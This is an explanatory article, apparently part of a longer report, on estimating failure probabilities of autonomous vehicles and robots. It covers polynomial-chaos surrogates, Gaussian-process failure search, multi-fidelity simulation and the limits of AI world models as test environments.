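Even efficient sampling methods usually need hundreds or thousands of simulated runs. For the crop-row vehicle, Joshi and colleagues found that producing and interpreting the camera images takes over 99% of the simulation time. Their method, GAS, first replaces the images with a simple model of the network's errors. It then replaces the whole loop with a polynomial (a sum of powers and products of the variables), which a computer can evaluate almost instantly.

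### Replacing the images with a bell curve

The generators used in proofs produce an image for each state. GAS skips the image and goes directly from the true state to an estimate of heading and distance that contains a realistic error. Joshi and colleagues build this perception surrogate in four steps:

1. They place an 11 by 11 grid over the safe region, which gives 121 combinations of heading and distance.
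2. At each grid point, the simulator produces images under randomly drawn crops, growth stages and light. The vehicle's network estimates the heading and distance from each image.
3. They calculate the mean and spread of the estimates at each point.
4. They fit polynomials to these means and spreads, which gives values for the states between the grid points.

To imitate the camera in state $x$, the program draws a random number $n$ from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and computes the estimate

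$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,n$$

Suppose the true heading is 5 degrees, and the network's estimates for that state have a mean of 4 degrees and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A draw of 1.5 then gives an estimate of 4 + 1.5 × 2 = 7 degrees, and the controller steers based on that estimate. Estimating the distance requires a separate draw.

Data from real fields support the bell curve as an approximation, but the curve can hide rare, large errors. In an invented example, the heading error normally has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, but one image in 1,000 produces an error of 20 degrees. Including those images raises the standard deviation only to about 2.1 degrees, and a bell curve that narrow practically never produces a 20-degree error.

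### Fitting a polynomial to the whole loop

Without images, the vehicle's next state depends on only four numbers: its heading, its distance from the centre line and the two random draws. GAS approximates this calculation using *generalized polynomial chaos*. (The "chaos" refers to random inputs and has nothing to do with the butterfly effect.)

The method uses *orthogonal* polynomials. Two polynomials are orthogonal if their product averages zero over the distribution of the input. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the first few are $1$, $x$, $x^2 - 1$ and $x^3 - 3x$. If $\Psi_i$ are the orthogonal polynomials, the approximation of a function $f$ is

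$$f(x) \approx \sum_i c_i \Psi_i(x), \qquad c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,\Psi_i(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[\Psi_i(x)^2]}$$

Orthogonality allows each coefficient $c_i$ to be calculated separately. The resulting polynomial has the smallest average squared error of any polynomial of the same degree.

A small average error does not guarantee accuracy for unusual inputs. The best approximation of $x^3$ by a polynomial of degree at most 2 is $3x$, because $\mathbb{E}[x^3 \cdot x]/\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 3$. At $x = 1$ it gives 3 instead of 1, but at $x = 4$ it gives 12 instead of 64. Inputs as extreme as 4 may be the ones that cause a crash, but they are so rare that they hardly affect the average error.

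For the crop-row vehicle, GAS uses polynomials of degree 4. With four variables, there is 1 constant term, 4 terms of degree 1, 10 of degree 2, 20 of degree 3 and 35 of degree 4. The total is 70, which agrees with the general formula for $n$ variables and degree $k$:

$$\binom{n+k}{k} = \binom{8}{4} = 70$$

Each state variable needs its own polynomial. To find the coefficients, GAS replaces the averages with weighted sums over selected input values. With five values per variable, this takes $5^4 = 625$ evaluations of the loop, none of which requires an image. The polynomials advance the vehicle by one step, so the program applies them 100 times to complete a run.

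### How fast and accurate is the result?

Simulating 1,000 vehicles directly took 19.5 hours. With GAS, collecting the images for the perception surrogate took 8.5 hours, and everything else, including 10,000 runs of the polynomial model, took less than a minute. GAS therefore finished 2.3 times as fast and produced ten times as many runs. At the same speed, 10,000 direct runs would take about 195 hours, or 23 times as long as GAS.

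At 99 of the 100 time steps, a statistical test found no significant difference between the two methods' estimates of the share of vehicles still safe. But with only 1,000 direct runs, the standard error can reach 1.6 percentage points, so the test could miss a difference of one or two points.

The distributions of heading and distance matched less closely. Joshi and colleagues report that the largest gap between the two methods' cumulative distributions stayed below 14 percentage points. With this many runs, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above about 4.5 points, so a gap close to 14 would reflect a real difference between the methods.

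They also tested GAS on four other systems, including self-driving carts and unmanned aircraft. Across all five, GAS estimated the probability of a safety violation at least 2.1 times as fast as direct simulation, and 3.7 times as fast on average. Its estimates matched those from direct simulation at 97% or more of the time steps.

GAS saves more time for developers who change the controller often, because they can reuse the perception surrogate. Testing ten controllers on the crop-row vehicle would take about 195 hours by direct simulation, but 8.5 hours plus a few minutes with GAS. If developers change the camera or the network, they have to collect new images.

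### Which inputs matter most?

Engineers can also use the polynomial to find out which uncertain inputs cause most of the variation in the result. A *Sobol index* is the share of the result's variance that one input explains on its own:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

To calculate the numerator, we fix the input $X_i$ at one value, average the result $Y$ over all the other inputs, and measure how much this average varies as $X_i$ changes.

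For example, suppose crop-row vehicles start at different distances from the centre line, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and the camera adds an independent 2-degree heading error at each step. Under the simplified steering equations, about 61% of the initial differences remain after 100 steps of 0.05 seconds, which gives a standard deviation of 3.0 centimetres. The camera errors contribute a standard deviation of 1.4 centimetres. The variances are about 9.2 and 1.9 square centimetres, so the Sobol index of the starting distance is $9.2/11.1$, or 0.83. A farmer who wants the vehicles to stay closer together would gain more from placing them carefully at the start than from buying a better camera.

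An input can affect the result even if its index is zero. If the result is $X_1 X_2$ and both inputs average zero, neither explains any variance on its own, although together they explain all of it. The indices also describe ordinary variation, so an input with a low index could still cause most of the rare crashes.

GAS calculated the indices for the vehicles' starting states 1.4 times as fast as direct simulation, with an average error of 0.0004 and a maximum error of 0.06.

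### More variables

The polynomial grows quickly when engineers add variables:

| Variables | Terms (degree 4) | Evaluations with five values per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 625 |
| 6 | 210 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 1,001 | about 9.8 million |
| 20 | 10,626 | about 95 trillion |

The number of images can become a problem sooner. A third state variable with 11 values would increase the grid from 121 points to 1,331. At the same rate, collecting the images would take about 94 hours, nearly five times as long as the original direct simulation.

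GAS keeps the number of variables low by leaving out the environmental conditions. The perception surrogate combines all crops, growth stages and light levels into one mean and one spread for each state. This saves a great deal of computation but discards information about which conditions a particular vehicle is in.

### Errors that persist

The perception surrogate draws a new error at every step, independently of the previous one. If fog were among the conditions, the surrogate would simulate it as if it came and went ten times a second. Real fog usually lasts for the whole run, so the network may make a similar error in every image.

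Suppose each error pushes a vehicle sideways by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors at 100 steps are independent, they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100}\,\sigma = 10\sigma$. If the same random error instead repeats at every step, the standard deviation of the sum is $100\sigma$, ten times as large.

Steering doesn't remove this difference. In the simplified equations for the crop-row vehicle, an independent 2-degree error at each step produces a spread of about 1.4 centimetres after 100 steps. If each vehicle draws one error from the same bell curve and keeps it, the spread is about 14 centimetres. About 10% of the vehicles that start on the centre line would then hit the stems within those five seconds, compared with practically none when the errors are independent.

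A persistent camera error also changes which input matters most. In the earlier Sobol example, making the error constant reduces the index of the starting distance from 0.83 to about 0.05, so a better camera would then help far more than setting the starting distance carefully.

Even if only 10% of the error's variance comes from a part that stays constant during a run, and the rest is independent, the sum has a standard deviation of about $33\sigma$, over three times the value for fully independent errors.

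The good match between GAS and direct simulation is weak evidence that GAS avoids this problem, because Joshi and colleagues write the original simulation in the same form, with the conditions as a random input to each step. Peper and colleagues also redraw the environment at each step in their model of a camera-guided system.

Experiments with simulated cars show that the duration of an error can matter more than its frequency. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, bypassed the sensors of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and gave it the true positions of other road users with errors added. In one test, the car followed another vehicle to a red light but sometimes failed to detect that vehicle. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the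 gaps in detection had a much greater effect. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even when it detected the vehicle infrequently.

Short errors were sometimes harmful. In another test, the car repeatedly lost track of a pedestrian crossing the road and treated each new detection as a new person. When this happened in about half of the images, the car could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. *PEM* (2023), a paper on similar error models, points out that the kinds of perception accuracy a car needs may depend on its driving software.

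One remedy is to sample the conditions once per run and use a separate perception surrogate for each condition. If each of the crop-row vehicle's four growth stages needed as many images as the combined surrogate, collecting them would take 34 hours, so direct simulation would be faster for a single test of 1,000 vehicles.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses each set of conditions separately, then bounds the probability of an error over any sequence of them. The method can therefore account for a long period of fog, but it still assumes that the state and the current condition fully determine the distribution of estimates. Errors that persist for other reasons, such as a smear on the lens, would need their own condition.

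### Choosing the next simulation

GAS collects images over the whole safe region, including many states far from a failure. Engineers can save more runs by using earlier results to choose each new run, often with a *Gaussian process*. This surrogate predicts the result for an untested input and estimates the uncertainty of its prediction, which is small near tested inputs and larger elsewhere. It assumes that similar inputs have similar results. One common choice sets the correlation between the results for two inputs at distance $r$ to $e^{-r/\ell}$. If $\ell$ is 1, the correlation is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 3.

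Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a Gaussian process to predict whether each input leads to a failure. In each round, they choose three new simulations:

- One explores the input with the greatest uncertainty, with a preference for inputs that are likely in operation.
- One refines the boundary between safe and failing inputs, where the predicted chance of failure is 50%.
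- One samples the predicted failure region, in proportion to how likely each input is in operation.

They then update the surrogate and repeat. At the end, they use the surrogate to classify a fine grid of inputs as safe or failing, and calculate the share of the total probability in the failing inputs.

They tested the method on a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing approaches. X-Plane produced the images, and a simulation counted as a failure if the network did not detect the runway. The search varied the aircraft's distance from the runway and its angle of approach. It found 571 failures in 999 simulations, whereas ordinary random sampling would be expected to find about six. Correcting for how often each approach occurs gave an estimated failure probability of 0.58%.

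The estimate settled after just over 400 simulations. Plain Monte Carlo simulation would need about 17,000 to estimate the same probability with a relative error of 10%. Nobody knows the true probability for the runway detector, so a stable estimate could still be wrong. On three simple test problems with known answers, the method's average error was below 1%.

Exploration is essential to avoid missing failure regions, the problem described earlier. On a test problem with two separate failure regions, Moss and colleagues allowed each combination of rules 90 simulations. Boundary refinement alone had an average error of 94%, because it could concentrate on one region and miss the other. Exploration alone had an error of 4.4%, and all three rules together had 3.6%.

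The runway search had only two variables and left out the weather. Moss and colleagues suggest adding weather and time of day, but covering more variables requires more simulations. The time to fit an ordinary Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of simulations, so ten times as many would take about 1,000 times as long to fit. The 0.58% also depends on the assumed distribution of approaches, which was not based on flight records.

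Newer methods are designed to get more from each simulation. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* uses the same runs to train a Gaussian process and to estimate the failure probability. The goal is to need hundreds of runs instead of thousands. It also keeps drawing some samples from the real distribution, which, as described earlier, partly addresses the problem of missed failure regions. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to classify a large random sample after simulating only a small part of it, and adds a certificate based on conformal prediction.

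Other studies use Gaussian processes only to find dangerous situations. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) searches for dangerous driving scenarios, such as those with very little time left before a collision.

### Combining cheap and costly simulators

A surrogate can also work alongside the simulator instead of replacing it. In *multi-fidelity* methods, engineers combine a few runs of a detailed, costly simulator with many runs of a cheaper one. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, review several ways of doing this. One is the *control variate*, which uses the cheap simulator to correct for chance in the costly simulator's sample:

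$$\hat P = \hat P_{\text{costly}} + \beta\,\big(\hat P_{\text{cheap, many}} - \hat P_{\text{cheap, few}}\big)$$

The "few" runs use the same random conditions as the slow simulator's runs, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the system fails in 1.2% of 1,000 slow runs. In the fast simulator, it fails in 1.5% of the same 1,000 cases, but in only 1.0% of 100,000 cases. The 1,000 cases were probably harder than average, so with $\beta = 1$ the corrected estimate is $1.2 + 1.0 - 1.5 = 0.7\%$. The method works even if the fast simulator's failure rate is wrong, because its average error cancels in the subtraction.

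The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two simulators' results and on the cost of a cheap run as a fraction $c$ of a costly one. For the best division of a fixed budget between two simulators, Chaudhuri and Willcox's formula becomes

$$\frac{\text{variance with both}}{\text{variance with the costly one alone}} = \Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\sqrt{c}\Big)^2$$

A value below 100% means that the combination improves the estimate:

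| Correlation | Cheap simulator 100 times as fast | Cheap simulator 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 125% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 6% | 40% |

Estimating a failure probability requires the simulators' pass-or-fail results to be correlated. Two simulators could predict similar distances between cars in nearly every run and still differ on which runs end in a crash. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses the same correction with real drives in place of the more compute-intensive simulator.

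Simulators may agree much less than this method requires. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared detailed driving simulators with simpler ones that give the car the true positions of other road users. The two kinds gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but nearly all of the matches were passes. The car failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of scenarios. The reported error rates imply a correlation between the results of about 0.05 for one system and −0.14 for the other. With correlations this weak, and simple simulators only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as detailed ones, a control variate would be useless here.

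*SimFusion* instead tries to predict when the simulators will agree. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both and trained a classifier on the results. During a search for failures, they use the cheap simulator when the classifier is confident that the verdicts will match, and the costly one otherwise. The table shows the average number of failures found in the same amount of time, all confirmed in the costly simulator:

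| Test | Costly simulator only | Surrogate that predicts the outcome | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Another car cutting in | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change on a highway | 16 | 37 | 44 |

*SimFusion* also used 31% fewer runs of the slow simulator than the search that used only that simulator. The reported times exclude the initial data collection, which took 7.4 hours for the first driving system. Much of the gain came from mixing the simulators, since *SimFusion* found only 17% to 22% more failures than a search that chose between them at random.

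When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator and reran them in the slower one, 20% of the braking scenarios and 16% of the highway scenarios failed. *SimFusion* is useful for finding faults to fix, but its counts therefore do not give a failure probability.

*Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) uses a Gaussian process to choose both the next test and the simulator that runs it. This method found failures about as well as a search with a single simulator, using much less computation. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) extends the choice to three simulators.

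When the verdicts are poorly correlated, engineers can estimate a probability by using the fast simulator to build a proposal for importance sampling. They then use the slow simulator to check whether each sampled run fails. According to Chaudhuri and Willcox, errors in the fast simulator need not bias the estimate, but as in the earlier corridor example, the proposal can still miss a whole kind of failure. If the fast simulator gives the car everyone's true position, it cannot show that the car misses pedestrians in fog, so the proposal would not sample fog more often.

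## Can AI-generated worlds stand in for the real one?

Most of the surrogates in the previous section save time by leaving out the camera images. World models, neural networks that predict what will be observed after each action, learn from recordings to generate those images. Engineers could use them to test a machine in places and weather for which nobody has built a simulator. Tests in several world models have ranked versions of robot software in nearly the same order as real trials. But other tests found that world models often show a robot succeeding when the real robot fails, which is a serious error in a safety test.

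### How a generated test works

Roboticists call the software that chooses a robot's actions a *policy*. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, test a policy as follows:

1. The policy receives a starting image and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and chooses an action.
2. The world model generates the image that the robot's camera would record after that action.
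3. The policy receives the generated image and chooses its next action. This repeats until the horizon.
4. A judge, in this case an AI model that can interpret images, decides whether the robot completed the task.
5. The share of successful runs is the estimated success rate.

If $\pi$ is the policy, $W$ the world model and $\hat o_t$ the image at step $t$, each turn of the loop is

$$a_t = \pi(\hat o_0, \ldots, \hat o_t), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} \sim W(\hat o_0, \ldots, \hat o_t,\; a_t)$$

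The world model replaces both the camera function and the motion function of the crop-row vehicle, and the true state $x_t$ no longer appears. A hand-built simulator stores the position of every object, so it can calculate whether two of them have collided. A world model that produces only images keeps no record of objects or their positions, and a cup can vanish from one image to the next without breaking any rule in the software.

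The advantage of AI-generated worlds is that nobody has to build the scene. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, note that a conventional simulator needs a 3D model of every object and handles soft materials poorly. Matching the simulator's images to those from the real camera can take months.

The judge can also make mistakes. For the benchmark *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), two AI models labelled videos as successes or failures and agreed on 90% of them. People checked a sample of the agreed labels and confirmed 97%. An error rate of 3% hardly matters when comparing policies that succeed 40% and 80% of the time, but it is too high for measuring a failure probability of 1%.

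### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced its own world model for driving in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also set the time of day, the weather or a whole scene by describing it in words.

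Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a snow-covered street lined with palm trees. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there. Waymo says this gives the most realistic results because the simulation starts from real footage.

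The announcement contains many videos but no accuracy figures. It does not report how closely the generated lidar data match real lidar data, or whether Waymo's software succeeds and fails in the same situations in the generated world as in the real one.

Lidar is a particular concern in scenes that the fleet has never recorded. Genie 3 could learn what a flood looks like from ordinary video, but that video contains no lidar data. Still water can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor, so a flooded street may look very different in lidar data than in camera images. The model has to infer the lidar data from other scenes.

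As with any simulator, the share of generated tornadoes in which the car fails gives a failure probability only when combined with an estimate of how often the cars will meet each kind of tornado.

### Comparisons with real robots

Robot arms provide better evidence because researchers can repeat the same task on a real robot. Choromanski and colleagues adapted Google's video generator Veo to a two-armed robot and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The trials covered eight versions of a policy and five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box.

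The first experiment covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction in both worlds. The video model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low. The model had difficulty with contact between the gripper and small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere.

The researchers then tested scenes unlike those in the training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object to handle, then built similar scenes with real props. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. This is limited evidence, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

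Other studies also report high correlations. *dWorldEval* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of about 0.9 in two sets of simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot. Its world model predicts a progress score along with each image, and a run counts as a success if the final score is 1. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates across 12 combinations of policy and task.

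A high correlation does not mean that the predicted rates are correct. *ProWorld*'s results fit the line

$$\text{predicted success} = 0.82 \times \text{real success} + 10.5$$

with both rates in per cent. A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would get a prediction of about 19%. If the line holds for excellent policies too, one that fails 1% of the time would get a predicted failure rate of about 8%. The model is therefore useful for choosing between policies but would be misleading as a measure of safety.

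The direction of the error also differs between models. Veo's predictions were too pessimistic, while both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were. No single correction works for all world models, so each needs its own comparison with real trials.

Some comparisons use a conventional simulator as the reference instead of a real robot. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies from 300 starting states each in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The policies' success rates in the world model differed from those in LIBERO by an average of 2.8 percentage points, a difference that chance could produce with 300 runs. A world model can therefore closely imitate a simulator, but this test did not measure how well either one matches a real robot.

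### Using a world model as an alarm

A world model can also monitor a real robot while it works. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, did this for a two-armed robot that a technician steers remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. They trained a small world model only on recordings of normal work. The model predicts what the robot will observe next and how uncertain that prediction is. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

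The monitor correctly classified 95% of the failed runs and 88% of the normal ones, or 92% overall. In one example, the uncertainty rose quickly before the robot dropped the cable. The test set had only nine failures and seven normal runs.

Ward and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, the statistical method that Geng and colleagues used to extend their proofs to the original images. They had only seven normal runs for this, so the method cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eight, even if future runs resemble the earlier ones. A harmless change, such as a different background colour, can also raise the uncertainty.

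### Success where the real robot fails

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence against using world models for testing in *World Models Dream of Success*. They took recordings of successful runs and changed the robot's actions partway through, for example by making it release an object too early or grip it too weakly. They ran the changed actions in a simulator or on a real robot to see which failed, then tested whether a world model predicted those failures.

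One of the models predicts how well the task will go in each run, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average score was 0.601 on 484 failed runs in LIBERO and 0.603 on the corresponding successful runs. The score was therefore almost completely insensitive to whether the robot's actions would work, and 79% of the failures scored above 0.5.

Xu and colleagues also tested a video-generating model on a real robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down, after training the model on successful runs in the same scene. For 65 of 71 real failures, the predicted final image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure probably exaggerates the problem. In a later test with 15 failures, 13 predictions were successes by this measure, but a majority of human raters judged only eight to be successes. Even by the raters' count, an engineer who relied on those videos would have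 missed about half of the failures.

One likely reason is that the models learn mostly from successful runs. Suppose that in every recording the gripper closes around a cup and the cup then rises. A model that predicts the cup will rise whatever the gripper does fits these recordings just as well as one that has learned that the gripper must close first.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $f(x, a)$ be any prediction based on the situation $x$ and the action $a$. If the recordings contain only one action for each situation, $a = \pi(x)$, then the prediction

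$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

ignores the action but has exactly the same error on the training data. The proof shows that training allows this mistake, not that every network makes it. A network may still learn the effect of an action from similar situations.

This is especially harmful when engineers test a new policy. A poor policy makes mistakes that don't appear in the successful recordings, so the world model has the least information about the actions the test should catch. In one example from Li and colleagues, the robot misses an object, but an earlier world model shows it picking the object up.

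### Failures of the wrong kind

Developers usually want to know why a policy fails as well as how often. Zhang and colleagues compared seven world models with RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, on 20 tasks. They ran five policies 50 times per task and labelled the kind of each failure and the stage at which it happened. They also repeated the runs in RoboTwin itself to measure how much the results vary by chance:

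| Measure | RoboTwin repeated | Seven world models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of policies' success rates | 0.94 | −0.31 to 0.60 |
| Correlation of failure rates at each stage | 0.90 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| Average error in the frequency of each kind of failure | 6 points | 16 to 34 points |

Even the model that best predicted success rates was almost useless for predicting where different policies would fail. In one task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. It failed to grasp the small block in 66% of the RoboTwin runs, but in only 6% of the runs generated by a model called DreamDojo, where most failures happened while placing the block. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would have tried to improve the robot's placing instead of its grasping.

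These correlations are far lower than the 0.9 or more in other studies, partly because the calculations differ. Zhang and colleagues compare policies within each task and then average the results. *ProWorld* combines different tasks in one correlation, so a model can score well by predicting lower success rates on harder tasks. *PrimeSim* used policies with success rates from 29% to 85%, which are easier to rank than policies of similar quality. The world models also differ, and in the favourable studies, developers tested their own models. The lower correlations are probably more relevant to a developer choosing between two good policies for one task.

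Zhang and colleagues also tested the world models on small changes that make a policy start to fail. They found 60 pairs of similar scenes in which moving, turning or resizing an object greatly changed the success rate in RoboTwin. In 95% of 420 comparisons, the world models predicted too small a change. This is partly because the pairs were chosen for their large changes, and no model can overstate a drop from 100% to 0%. But many predictions were also in the wrong direction. Turning a bottle a further 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

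For an autonomous vehicle, the equivalent would be a simulator that shows performance declining gradually when the real system stops working at a particular sun angle or fog density. Engineers who used it to define the operational design domain could set the limits too wide.

### Searching for conditions that break a world model

A model can be accurate on average and still fail badly in a few ordinary situations. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents BasinLens, a program that searches for such situations. It tests only conditions the environment allows, such as a different starting position, and does not alter individual pixels to trick the network.

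The program combines two methods. It uses a Gaussian process to estimate which untested conditions are likely to produce large errors. It also takes the worst conditions found so far and changes one setting at a time. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, there were 12,016 possible conditions, and each search could test 64:

| Search method | Searches that found a severe error |
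|---|---|
| Random | 10.9% |
| Gaussian process alone | 40.6% |
| BasinLens | 54.7% |

The random result suggests that very roughly one condition in 550 produces an error this severe. An ordinary test with a few dozen random conditions would usually find none of these errors. BasinLens's lead over the Gaussian process alone could be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues then tested whether the errors were isolated. In separate tests on the same task, the errors remained large with new random seeds, and conditions close to the worst ones had about twice the error of comparison groups. A policy that reaches these conditions could get a series of bad predictions.

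The search does not estimate how often these conditions occur in practice. It also requires the true outcome for every condition it tests. A simulator can provide this immediately, but a real robot would need a physical trial for each condition, and a search involving real tornadoes is impossible.

### Training on failures

The most obvious repair is to add failures to the training data. Xu and colleagues' version, CureWM, uses the altered runs described above, including those that still succeeded. The model can then compare different actions from the same starting point. The table compares CureWM with the same amount of extra training on the original data, for one set of LIBERO tasks:

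| Measure | Original data | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Failures scored above 0.5 | 80% | 30% |
| Successes scored at 0.5 or below | 31% | 38% |
| Chance of scoring a random success above a random failure | 50% | 74% |

The 30% came from the best of four training runs, which averaged 38%. On the real robot arm, the model had predicted outcomes resembling success for 27 of 30 failures, and this fell to 10 after the repair. Human raters judged none of the repaired model's 15 videos of failing actions to be successes, compared with eight before the repair.

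However, the second row of the table shows that the repaired model wrongly predicts failure for more of the successful runs. A model can eliminate false successes by predicting failure every time, and on another set of LIBERO tasks the original model nearly did. It scored only 2.5% of failures above 0.5, but it also scored 99% of successes at or below 0.5, and CureWM hardly changed either figure.

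The kind of failure in the training data matters too. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 altered runs that failed with training on 140 ordinary failures by a policy. The altered runs increased the difference between the average scores of successes and failures to 0.124, compared with only 0.014 for the ordinary failures. Ordinary failures differ from successful runs from the first step, so it may be harder for the model to learn which action caused the failure.

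The repair did not reliably improve predictions on new tasks. For example, training on failures with a cup did not clearly help with a cube. Xu and colleagues also did not test whether the repaired models are better at ranking policies, which is what an engineer would need them for.

In *ProWorld*, adding failures to the training data raised the correlation between predicted and real success rates from 0.93 to 0.95. According to the fitted lines, the predicted success rate for a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time fell from 26% to 19%, which is still nearly twice the real rate.

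### Other repairs

Li and colleagues argue that the network's design is a larger problem than its data. Many world models start as video generators, with the robot's actions added as an extra input that can have little effect on the video. The model from Li's team instead treats images, words and actions as parts of one sequence and learns from robot data alone.

To test this, *dWorldEval* measured the error in how the scene changes from one image to the next. An earlier model, WorldGym, had an error of 0.35 on successful runs and 0.65 on failed ones, compared with 0.32 and 0.35 for *dWorldEval*. Both models were trained on the same data, which included 1,000 failed runs, so adding failures had not been enough to fix the older design.

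Another approach is to generate failures deliberately. Many video generators start with random noise and gradually turn it into a video, so different noise produces a different future. StressDream searches for starting noise that leads to a chosen outcome, such as a failure (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, *FailureGen*, 2026). Like other forms of falsification, it can reveal failures that ordinary runs would rarely contain, but it can't show how often a real robot fails.

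*FailureGen* takes a robot's movements from a real failure and generates a video of the same movements in a different scene. Santhosh and colleagues used 75 such videos to train a failure detector for a robot that handles reels of electronic parts. The detector found 33 of 36 real failures and raised no false alarms in 41 normal runs. The best detector trained only on real recordings found 28 failures and raised five false alarms. With so few failures in the test, the difference in the number found could be due to chance. The study also measures how useful the videos are for training, and a video can be useful without correctly predicting what would have happened in the new scene.

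### Can anyone check a scene that nobody has recorded?

Every comparison in this section requires a known outcome from a real robot or a trusted simulator, which may not exist for a tornado or a flooded street. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that the most important events, including safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed set of training data. Nobody can fully check a generated version of such an event, but several partial checks are possible.

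One way to check a generated scene is to rebuild part of it. Choromanski and colleagues used edited images to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors on the keyboard. They recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This works for objects on a table, and a car company could flood a closed test track to check the generated lidar data, but it could not recreate a tornado.

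Engineers can also test a model on a condition they have recorded but left out of its training. Waymo's cars have driven in snow, so the company could leave its snow recordings out of the lidar training, generate snowy scenes and compare them with the real data. A good match would show that the model can extend its lidar predictions to one unfamiliar condition. It would be weaker evidence about floods, because water and snow reflect laser light differently.

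Some checks don't require a recording of the scene. Li and colleagues make the robot carry out a series of movements and then reverse them, so the last image should match the first. After 20 steps in each direction, the difference was 0.24 for their full model and 0.41 for a version without memory of earlier images. A large difference reveals a fault, but a small one is only weak evidence that the model is accurate, because a model that ignored every command and repeated the same image would show no difference.

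Engineers can also check generated scenes against known physics. If a lidar reflection in a foggy scene is much stronger than the fog formula allows at that distance and visibility, the model is wrong. This check doesn't require a real recording of that street in fog. However, such formulas cover only a few features of a scene, and they cannot predict how other drivers would react to a tornado.

The model's uncertainty is little help in judging a scene that nobody has recorded. Ward and colleagues' monitor uses it to detect unfamiliar scenes, but we already know this one is unfamiliar, so high uncertainty adds little information. Low uncertainty would not be reassuring either, because the monitor's guarantee holds only for runs that resemble those used to set its threshold.

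Because of these limits, a failure in a generated scene is easier to use than a success. If a car's software drives into the generated flood, engineers can look for the cause in its code, then check their explanation in a test with real water. But if the car stops safely, they still do not know whether it would recognise a real flood.

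## Do simulated results hold in the real world, and can the difference be corrected?

Engineers can check a simulator by running the same tests in simulation and on the real machine. Researchers who have done this found that simulated tests can miss real failures and can show failures that the real machine never has. Engineers can correct a simulated success rate with a fairly small number of these paired tests, but only for the conditions that the real tests covered.

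### False confidence and false alarms

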